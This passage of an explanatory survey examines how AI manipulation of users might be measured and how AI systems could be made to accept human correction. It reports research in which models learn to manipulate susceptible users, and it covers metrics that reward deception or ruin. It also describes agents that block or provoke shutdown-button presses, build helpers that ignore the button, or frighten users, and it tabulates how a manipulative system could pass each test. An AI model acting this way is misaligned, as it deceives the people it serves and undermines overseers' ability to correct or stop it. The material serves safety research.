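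Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides a person's wants when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those wants badly. This test requires knowing what the person wants, which their behaviour does not reveal. The test also has no natural zero point, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their wants.

An AI that is unsure which explanation is right may still gain by overriding someone. Suppose it is 99% sure that only the person's original wants count. Left alone, the person would score 10 points on those wants. The AI could give them an easily satisfied craving, worth 100 points if the craving counts. This would lower their score on the original wants to 9.5. The expected score with the craving is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so the AI creates the craving.

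### Assumptions that would identify a person's wants

Researchers can escape the result by assuming something about how people choose. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people usually pick the better option and make small mistakes more often than large ones. With V for the value of each plan to the person,

P(A) / P(B) = exp( V(A) − V(B) )

Under this assumption, we can calculate from the probabilities in the insurance example how much more the person values plan A than plan B. The difference is 0 after silence, 0.85 after the balanced account and 2.20 after the one-sided account. But the assumption implies that the one-sided account made plan A more valuable to the person. It lets us infer what they want by ruling out the possibility that a message corrupted their judgement.

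Other researchers model specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with what the person wants. This can work for biases the researchers thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a small set of "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions.

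Another option is to examine the person's reasoning. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She decides to bet too. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he will probably win because he seems confident. Her bet is consistent with both of these opposite goals. Reading her reasoning would reveal whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided the reader knew what each step represented.

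Researchers who study real people make similar assumptions when they choose a proxy, meaning something observable that stands in for manipulation.

### Change of opinion

The largest experiments measure how far an AI moves people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

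The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. About 36% to 42% of an earlier version's immediate effect remained a month later. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective of eight strategies, giving people a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

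The researchers also used language models and professional fact-checkers to evaluate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The training and prompting techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the false claims changed people's minds. A model might persuade people with its true claims and make more mistakes because it says more.

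A ten-point change in opinion looks the same whether someone weighed good evidence or gave in to a flood of claims they had no time to check. Comparing AI with human persuaders doesn't separate these cases either, because both can persuade by fair or unfair means. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with random crowd workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It reports that AI was more persuasive than the experts, but this result doesn't show whether the persuasion was fair.

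### Manipulative cues and their effects

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and what those techniques achieve. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the choice, and divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their decision.

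One group talked with a model that had instructions to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second group talked with a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards instead.

Another language model searched the public-policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the first model's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two models were about equally effective at changing people's views on public policy, and both did better than the cards. In finance, however, the manipulative instructions helped strengthen people's existing beliefs but not reverse them. In health, they made reversals more common, while the model without them strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

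Results for individual cues were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while attempts to malign other groups correlated with more. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

The frequency of cues is therefore a poor guide to their effects. Those effects are also an imperfect measure of manipulation, and the researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The comparison group wasn't neutral, since the cards also favoured one side. For ethical reasons, the studies used invented funds and supplements and caused no real harm, so they can't show how often manipulation causes the "significant harm" that the European Union's AI Act requires before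 it prohibits a manipulative technique.

### Labels from graders

Other tests use no human participants and have one AI grade another. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they expect to support human agency, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. They used 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 graded each reply, starting at 10 points and deducting points for faults on a list.

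Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. In the requests about value manipulation, simulated users with odd values, such as a love of palindromes, had to choose between that value and something conventional, such as money. A model scored well if it helped the user follow the odd value and badly if it steered them towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, compared with 56% for Meta's.

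A good friend might ask whether the palindromes were worth the money, but a model loses points for asking. A model that simply obeys avoids that deduction, so the test cannot easily distinguish respect for a person's values from compliance. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this overlap with following instructions may explain the relatively high scores.

To check o3's grades, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with the average human grade was 0.58 for o3, but agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 therefore matched the average better than individual people did, but people disagreed so much that their average is a weak standard.

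*CogManip* uses GPT-4o both to play the user in conversations with 13 models and to judge whether those models manipulated the user. Its results therefore depend on how well GPT-4o can imitate human reactions and recognise manipulation. The DeepMind researchers found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones, which gave them reason to be cautious about this kind of imitation.

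### Real conversations and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of potential "disempowerment", in which a conversation might distort someone's view of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude models rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

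Of the three forms of severe potential, the potential to distort reality was the most common, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. In one common pattern, users had Claude write complete messages to partners or relatives and appeared to send them unchanged. Some of those users may have sent exactly the message they wanted and others something they didn't mean, but their transcripts would look similar.

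A user's regret can sometimes help distinguish the two. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then told it things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality were more common, at 0.048%, but most of these users still expressed belief in it rather than regret. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, since people may regret something without returning to tell Claude, or may never realise that anything went wrong.

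More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every case "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise count.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from the user. For all three kinds of disempowerment, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, probably because those signs often included regret.

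These users chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But the pattern is what one would expect if people can recognise some harms, such as a message they regret, but usually not others, such as a false belief they have accepted.

### How a manipulative system could pass each test

Every proxy can miss manipulation, and every proxy can also penalise honest help.

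| Proxy | How a manipulative system could pass | How an honest system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Little change of opinion | Confirm a false belief the person already holds | Give good evidence that changes the person's mind |
| No false beliefs | Select true facts that mislead or frighten | Make an honest mistake |
| No later regret | Change the person so thoroughly that they never object | Give sound advice that turns out badly |
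| User approval | Flatter the person or change what they approve of | Give unwelcome news |
| No bad labels from graders | Avoid the techniques on the grader's list | Warn of a real danger in words that resemble an appeal to fear |

Some of these failures already occur. Sharma and colleagues found that an AI most often risked distorting users' view of reality by agreeing with them, for example by confirming their suspicions that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. A test that looks for changed opinions would miss many of these cases because the user already had the suspicion. In a separate experiment, their AI grader sometimes labeled two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A system could therefore learn to add such a phrase without changing its advice.

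Approval is especially weak evidence when the person gives it after being influenced. A user may sincerely give a thumbs up to an AI that convinced him he is a prophet. The final-reward objective discussed earlier has the same flaw.

The proxies fail in different cases, so using several is better than using one. A fact-checker might catch the false claim about spying relatives, and a grader might catch a true but frightening message about insurance. But an assistant that calmly presents accurate facts, selected to suit its own goal, could pass both checks. If the person never learns what it left out, they may also approve of the advice and never regret it.

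### When the measure becomes the target

A proxy can work reasonably well while people use it only to observe a system. For example, people might give similar ratings to flattering and accurate answers from an assistant not trained to seek approval. If developers then train the assistant on those ratings, they reinforce whatever raises them, including behaviour that was previously too rare to matter.

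*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports an early demonstration in which language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

An example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose 70% of susceptible users and 70% of other users approve of an honest reply, while all susceptible users but only 20% of the others approve of a manipulative one.

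| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.700 |
| Manipulate only susceptible users | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.706 |

Manipulating every user would severely lower the system's ratings, but manipulating only the susceptible ones gives the highest score of the three strategies. The advantage is less than one percentage point, but optimisation will still favour this strategy if the system can tell which users are susceptible. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would include two susceptible people on average, and about 13% of the time it would include none.

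Later work has tested related forms of optimisation with real people and real training tools. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading AI generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasiveness of two open models by 2.3 percentage points on average. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger GPT-4o model. For models their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

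The results for Anthropic's own training tools were less alarming. A preference model predicts which replies people will prefer, and developers often use its scores as the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little when there were more replies to choose from. The preference model did not favour disempowerment as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reduce it either. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than a full training run.

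Measures of good behaviour can have the same problem. A model trained on *HumanAgencyBench* could learn to ask clarifying questions whether or not it needed the answers. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore say developers should not use the benchmark's scores as a training target. Keeping a test out of training helps, but developers who repeatedly release whichever model scores best on it are still selecting for high scores.

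Sharma and colleagues suggest training on people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. A user who looks back after a year may notice a dependence that felt like good service at the time. But an assistant that talks to the user every day during that year could also influence how they later judge it.

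## Can freedom of choice be turned into a number for an AI to maximise?

The tests in the last section look for damage after an AI has influenced someone. A developer could instead reward the AI for keeping people free to choose. That would make human control part of the goal, and perhaps nobody would have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation. But the AI would need a number for how much freedom a person has.

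### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed how easily such a number becomes trivial. They compared sets of options, such as the insurance plans open to a person, and proposed three axioms for judging which set offers more freedom:

- Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
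- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they allow sets to be ranked only by the number of options they contain. For example, {A, B} and {C, D} must offer equal freedom, whatever the four options are. A alone and C alone offer equal freedom by the first axiom, so {A, B} and {C, B} do too, because the same option was added to each. B alone and D alone also offer equal freedom, so adding C to each makes {C, B} equal in freedom to {C, D}. Similar swaps work for larger sets. By the second and third axioms, an extra option always adds freedom, so a set with more options always ranks higher.

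If freedom is ranked by the number of options, three useless insurance plans offer more freedom than two good ones. An AI that maximised this ranking could score well by inventing plans that differ only in the colour of the letterhead.

The third axiom is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one person can have only plan A on blue paper and another can have only plan B, so neither has a choice. If both are also offered plan A on red paper, the first person can choose between two colours and the second between two plans, but the axiom implies that they are equally free. To avoid this result, someone has to judge how different two options are, or how much each is worth, and the ranking then depends on the kind of evaluation it was supposed to do without.

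### Empowerment

Counting also assumes that people get whichever option they pick. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, drops this assumption. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, meaning the largest amount of information the actions could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to their actions.

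Suppose a person has four buttons, and each reliably produces a different outcome. If they press all four equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. None remains once we know which button they pressed, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If someone disconnects the buttons and the outcome becomes random, knowing which button they pressed doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so their empowerment is 0.

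An assistant that maximises this quantity doesn't have to know what the person wants, which avoids many of the problems in the earlier sections. But for the same reason, the measure doesn't reflect changes in what they want. Suppose the person wants the first outcome, and the AI manipulates them into wanting the third. The buttons still work as before, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. Byrnes's example of someone brainwashed into an obsession with paperclips raises the same problem.

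Some researchers use effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the actions a person actually takes. A change in what the person wants can now affect the score, but the score is higher when they are undecided. Someone who always presses the third button has an effective empowerment of 0, because their action is certain. Someone who is equally likely to press any of the four has 2 bits. An AI could therefore gain 2 bits by making a decided person undecided.

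### A measure based on possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn the ability to attain a wide range of goals into a number:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over goals the person might have. V(g) is the probability that they would attain goal g if they wanted it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable options.

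Compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, where each toss has two possible outcomes of its own. Set ζ to 2. The certain outcomes give

W = log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

With the coin tosses, the person could aim for any of four outcomes but would get it only half the time, so

W = log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the loss of reliability. W can also be negative. If one of four outcomes occurs at random whatever the person does, W is log₂(4 × (1/4)²) = −2 bits. If one outcome is certain whatever they do, W is 0. W is therefore higher for a fixed outcome than for a random one, although the person controls neither.

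The AI never tries to find out which goal a person has, because Heitzig and Potham regard people's preferences as changeable and impossible to identify. It earns no reward for satisfying people's wants, so it gains nothing by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. But W, like empowerment, does not change when the AI changes what a person wants. For the person with four working buttons, W is log₂ 4 = 2 bits whichever outcome the AI makes them want.

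### Mistakes, promises and other people

Unlike empowerment, W allows for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly with the noisy rationality described earlier. If a person chooses among k options that each lead to a different goal, and habit plays no part, the chance that they pick the one they want is

V = e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where b measures how reliably they choose. The table uses b = 3 and ζ = 2.

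| Number of options | Chance of picking the one they want | W (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Empowerment keeps growing as the list gets longer, but W peaks at about 19 options because, beyond that point, people lose more through mistakes than they gain from the extra options.

The measure also rewards an AI for making promises. Suppose a person wants the AI to do either task A or task B and can press one of two buttons. If the AI commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, someone who never makes mistakes can get either task, so W is 1 bit. If the AI does A without asking, W is 0. If it has a secret plan for responding to the buttons, the person can only guess which to press, and W falls to −1. In this model, people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig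 and Potham admit that this assumption isn't realistic, but they chose it because it gives the AI a reason to rule out bad actions in advance.

To combine the power of several people, the AI tries to minimise a total of the form

Σ 2^(−ξW)

in which people with little power weigh most. With ξ (xi) set to 1, two people who have 1 bit each give a total of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses their last choice, their term alone rises to 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham connect this to the idea of minimal individual rights.

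The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with 1 bit each give a total of 1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two rise to 3 bits, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the AI would make the trade. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 paper by the same two researchers, shows more generally that one person's last choice is safe from gains to k others, who also start with 1 bit each, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20.

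### What an AI would do with this measure

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure on a simulated robot in a small grid. A person was behind a locked door, and the robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

Both papers also calculate how the robot would behave when a person orders it to do A or B but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Asking for confirmation catches some mistakes but delays the result. The 2025 paper finds that the robot asks for confirmation twice, and the 2026 paper finds that it asks once. The only relevant difference is that the later formula also counts the delay in the final, successful round. This seemingly small modelling decision changes how often the robot checks its orders.

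An AI that maximises freedom of choice will sometimes withhold an option. Suppose the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. With the paper's example numbers, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any given step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that, but the same reasoning applies to anything risky and irreversible someone might want to do.

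In the paper's example, a person has a button that destroys the robot and can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help. If the robot expects a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will press the button at each step, it leaves the button working only if they could attain at least about 92 of those goals without the robot. The model treats that chance as fixed, but a robot that could lower it by persuasion would have a reason to do so, because people would then keep both the button and the robot's help.

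In another of the paper's examples, the measure rewards deception. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| Choices | Chance for the first person | Chance for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |

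Each person does best by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose, so if both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total that the robot tries to minimise is then 1 + 9 = 10. The robot therefore deceives both people by convincing each that the other will defect, because both then cooperate and the total falls to about 3.6.

Heitzig and Potham say the better result might justify the deception. They also suggest a separate penalty on the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects them to do. That would discourage such lies but bring back the problem of weighing false beliefs against benefits, which a measure of freedom might have seemed to avoid.

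### Where the value judgements are

The 2026 paper derives its formula for a person's power, W, from seven axioms. Two resemble those of Pattanaik and Xu. One is that all goals are treated alike, and the other is that a goal the person can attain equally well in two situations should not affect which situation gives them more power. When every outcome is certain, W is the logarithm of the number of goals the person can attain, so an AI that maximises W is again maximising that number.

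The amount of freedom measured depends on the list of goals. Suppose a person can choose between two insurance plans, a choice worth 1 bit, and the AI offers to replace it with a single plan printed on their choice of four colours of paper. If the list treats each colour as a separate goal, the new choice is worth 2 bits and the AI prefers it, but if the list distinguishes only between plans, the new choice is worth 0 bits. The axioms require only that every possible state belongs to at least one goal, and both lists can meet that requirement.

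The parameters also contain judgements.

| Part of the measure | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Set of goals | Which outcomes count as different |
| ζ | How many unreliable options are worth one reliable option |
| ξ | How strongly to protect the people with least power |
| η (eta) | How far more power later can make up for less power now |
| ρ (rho) | How strongly to avoid uncertainty about people's future power |
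| Discount factor for people | How much it matters that a goal takes longer to attain |
| Discount factor for the AI | How much people's later power matters |

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls the parameters normative. It also suggests replacing the plain sum over goals with a weighted one, in which goals the person is likely to have count for more. Paper colours would then matter less than plans. But the AI would have to learn those weights from the person, so it could gain by changing them. The paper also warns that training could produce a convenient but wrong list of goals or model of human behaviour, which would make the AI overestimate how much power people have.

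### Keeping only the options that matter

Mitelut and colleagues exclude trivial options by counting only those that lead to well-being. They describe agency as the capacity to act effectively in the world, which requires people to be able to predict the results of their actions and to change what happens. A person who has many buttons to press but doesn't know what they do has little agency in this sense.

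The feeling of being in control is not enough either, because an AI could take over decisions while leaving that feeling intact. Mitelut and colleagues review evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people can feel they caused something when they did not. In their simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They tentatively propose a fixed limit on how far an AI may influence people's values.

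Their definition deals with the coloured paper, but it requires someone to judge which options lead to well-being. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems should increasingly make this judgement, because people will find it harder to predict the effects of advanced systems' actions. This is hard to reconcile with human control, because an AI that decides which options are good for a person can remove all the others and still report that it has preserved the person's agency.

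### Helping one person at another's expense

A measure of one person's freedom does not account for anyone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left them with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acted at random would have. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts at each level of ability.

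| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants trained to infer the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistants had less reason to freeze anyone, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The problem therefore isn't specific to empowerment, and in these grids the empowerment objective was often the less harmful of the two.

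Assistants disempowered bystanders in different ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and spent the rest of the episode standing on the goal. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it didn't help the user. This second case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes moves the box by accident. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, since that assistant would never move the box.

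Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the bystander's losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. The proof is mostly a matter of adding up gains and losses, but it shows that disempowerment depends on which opportunities the assistant takes as well as on the structure of the environment.

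Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their own goals less often. The sum weighted both people equally, and the researchers see no objectively correct weights. These were simple simulations with scripted people, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often real assistants would harm bystanders.

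### A formula that rewards ruin

Max Harms multiplied his penalty on value change, described earlier, by a different measure of power. He thinks people have power when what happens depends on what they do, not merely when they get what they want. His example is Queen Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite food 90% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power is nearly 57. If they ignore her order and always bring her favourite, which they infer from her body language, she eats better but her power is 0.

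Suppose for simplicity that a person's action shows exactly which values it serves, and that the AI can bring about any outcome. Let f(u, v) be the outcome the AI brings about when the person has values u but acts as someone with values v would. Harms's formula is then

power = average of [ v(f(u, v)) − v(f(u, u)) ]

where v(outcome) is how good the outcome is according to v. The first term evaluates what happens when the person acts on v, and the second evaluates what happens when they act on u instead. A large difference means that the action matters. The average is over values u and v drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Harms fixed the distribution because an AI could otherwise increase the score by making people's real values more random, much as it could with effective empowerment.

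In 2025 he published a description of a serious flaw in the formula. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two value systems. Each gives 10 to its own preferred outcome and 0 to the other's, and both give −100 to ruin. One AI always obeys. Another obeys only when the person's action doesn't match their values, and causes ruin when it does.

| Case | Probability | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
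|---|---|---|---|
| Action matches values | 1/2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Action does not match values | 1/2 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average | | 5 | 55 |

The ruinous AI scores eleven times as much as the obedient one. When the action matches the values, the two terms are equal and cancel out, so ruin doesn't lower the score. When they don't match, the threat of ruin makes the second term very low, and subtracting it raises the score. Worse ruin would raise it further. Real people mostly act on their own values, so in practice this AI would almost always choose ruin.

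In 2024, Harms called a related property of the formula worrying, but he found this flaw only later, while working on a toy problem. As far as he knows, none of the other researchers who read the proposal noticed it.

He considered two repairs. One is to drop the second term and maximise the average of v(f(u, v)). The obedient AI then scores 10 and the ruinous one −45. But when a person's instructions are ambiguous, the AI would favour whatever is good according to typical or simple values. If most values favour an AI with more resources, the AI might gather power until the person clarified their instructions.

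The other repair keeps the subtraction but draws the person's values in the second term separately from the values they act on. Ruin then no longer cancels out in the same way, and the obedient AI scores 5 and the ruinous one 2.5. But the formula still rewards outcomes that people with other values would hate. Suppose each value system has one more outcome that it rates at 9 and the other rates at −100. An AI that brings about this outcome for the values the person acts on scores 9 − (−45.5) = 54.5. It would give people something slightly worse than their favourite outcome, just because people with the opposite values would find it terrible. Harms didn't give this example, but he was uneasy that the subtraction remained, and he doubted that the repaired formula captured what power means.

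Harms discarded the formula and kept it only as a warning. He still thinks corrigibility is a promising aim for developers, but says the main lesson is not to trust his mathematics. The flaw doesn't show that every measure of power fails. W, for example, can't fail in this way because it has no term that subtracts a person's values. But Harms's formula ranked ruin above obedience even though it gave sensible answers in simple cases, such as the queen's servants.

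### Does softer maximisation help?

Heitzig and Potham know that their measure probably misses something important about power, and that an AI might exploit the gap. They therefore have it maximise softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ)

where Q is the action's score in bits and β (beta) sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is infinite, it always picks the action with the highest score. In their grid experiment β rose to 5 by the end of training, which makes an action 32 times as likely for each extra bit.

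This can help when only a few actions have badly wrong scores. Suppose an AI can take any of a million ordinary helpful actions that score 5 bits each, or one harmful action wrongly scored at 15 bits. A full maximiser always takes the harmful action. With β = 1, the harmful action is about 1,000 times as likely as any single helpful one, but there are a million helpful ones, so the AI takes the harmful action only about 0.1% of the time. With β = 2, the chance rises to about 51%, and with β = 5 it is nearly certain. The right β therefore depends on how many actions there are and how wrong the worst score is, and developers are unlikely to know either.

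Soft maximisation also holds the AI back when a high score is accurate. If the action that scores 15 were a real breakthrough and the other million actions were only moderately useful, an AI with β = 1 would almost never choose the breakthrough.

Softness also cannot correct a score that ranks actions in the wrong order. If we apply the same rule to Harms's two AIs and treat their scores as bits, the ruinous policy is 32 times as likely as the obedient one even at β = 0.1. Lowering β further brings the two probabilities closer, but no positive β makes the obedient policy more likely than the ruinous one.

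Because the AI chooses partly at random, it sometimes takes actions that it correctly scores as terrible. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step adds up to a 63% chance over a million steps. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world. Since the robot might press one of these by mistake, it has a reason to stop opening boxes once they become too dangerous. A lower β makes stopping the better choice sooner, but also makes the robot more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it had a low β and then act with a higher one. Its plan would then allow for more mistakes than it makes, but would still rely on the same measure of power, with any flaws that measure has.

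## Can an agent be useful and still let people overrule it?

Max Harms found the flaw in his measure of power before anyone had built an AI around it. A developer who finds such a flaw in a running system needs to be able to switch the system off. Shutdown is the simplest case of respecting a human choice, because the person has only two options and the agent can easily tell which they picked. It is still difficult because an agent that is off can't pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running.

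### Making the agent indifferent to the button

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a collection of texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with the obvious solutions. Let U_N be a score for normal work and U_S a score for shutting down cleanly. A programmer could write code that replaces U_N with U_S when someone presses a button. But until then the agent judges everything by U_N, and a press would lower its U_N score, so it has a reason to block the button or delete the code.

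The programmer could instead use one objective that equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. An agent with this objective that expects a score of 100 from working and 60 from shutting down tries to prevent a press. If a setback cuts the 100 to 40, it tries to cause a press, for example by scaring the user. Rescaling the scores to be equal works only until the agent's prospects change.

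Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues studied in detail, keeps the two sides equal by adding a compensation to the score for shutting down:

compensation = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if someone presses]

Here it is 100 − 60 = 40 before the setback and 40 − 60 = −20 after it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for such a construction. The agent should want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite itself, should not want to prevent a press, and should not want to cause one.

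The compensation doesn't achieve all of this. Because the agent always values the button being pressed and not being pressed equally, its total is E[U_N if nobody presses], so it plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it can build a helper that obeys the button, for a score of 100, or a slightly faster one that ignores the button, for 101. It will build the faster one. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to repair a part that matters only during shutdown.

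The agent may even cause the user to press the button. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning 100 or 0, so it is worth 50 on average. If the agent arranges to frighten the user into pressing the button whenever the project fails, then the project succeeds in every case where nobody presses. E[U_N if nobody presses] rises to 100, although the project has not improved.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, a repair that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent's score is the sum of what it would get in two cases, one where the button is held down and one where it is kept up, in both cases by something outside the agent's control. Frightening the user no longer raises the score, because the project is worth 50 with the button up whatever the user feels. The agent also has a reason not to build a helper that ignores the button, because doing so would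 earn a low score with the button down.

Neither version gives the agent a reason to keep the user properly informed. Indifference removes one motive for manipulation but leaves the others in place. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which manipulating a user slightly increases the agent's ordinary reward and sometimes stops the user from asking for a shutdown they want. Both kinds of agent manipulate the user, whose expected value is then −1/4, compared with 0 for an immediate shutdown.

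### Giving the agent a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to make correction useful to the agent. Its robot aims to do whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human decide. The robot learns something about what the human wants from that decision.

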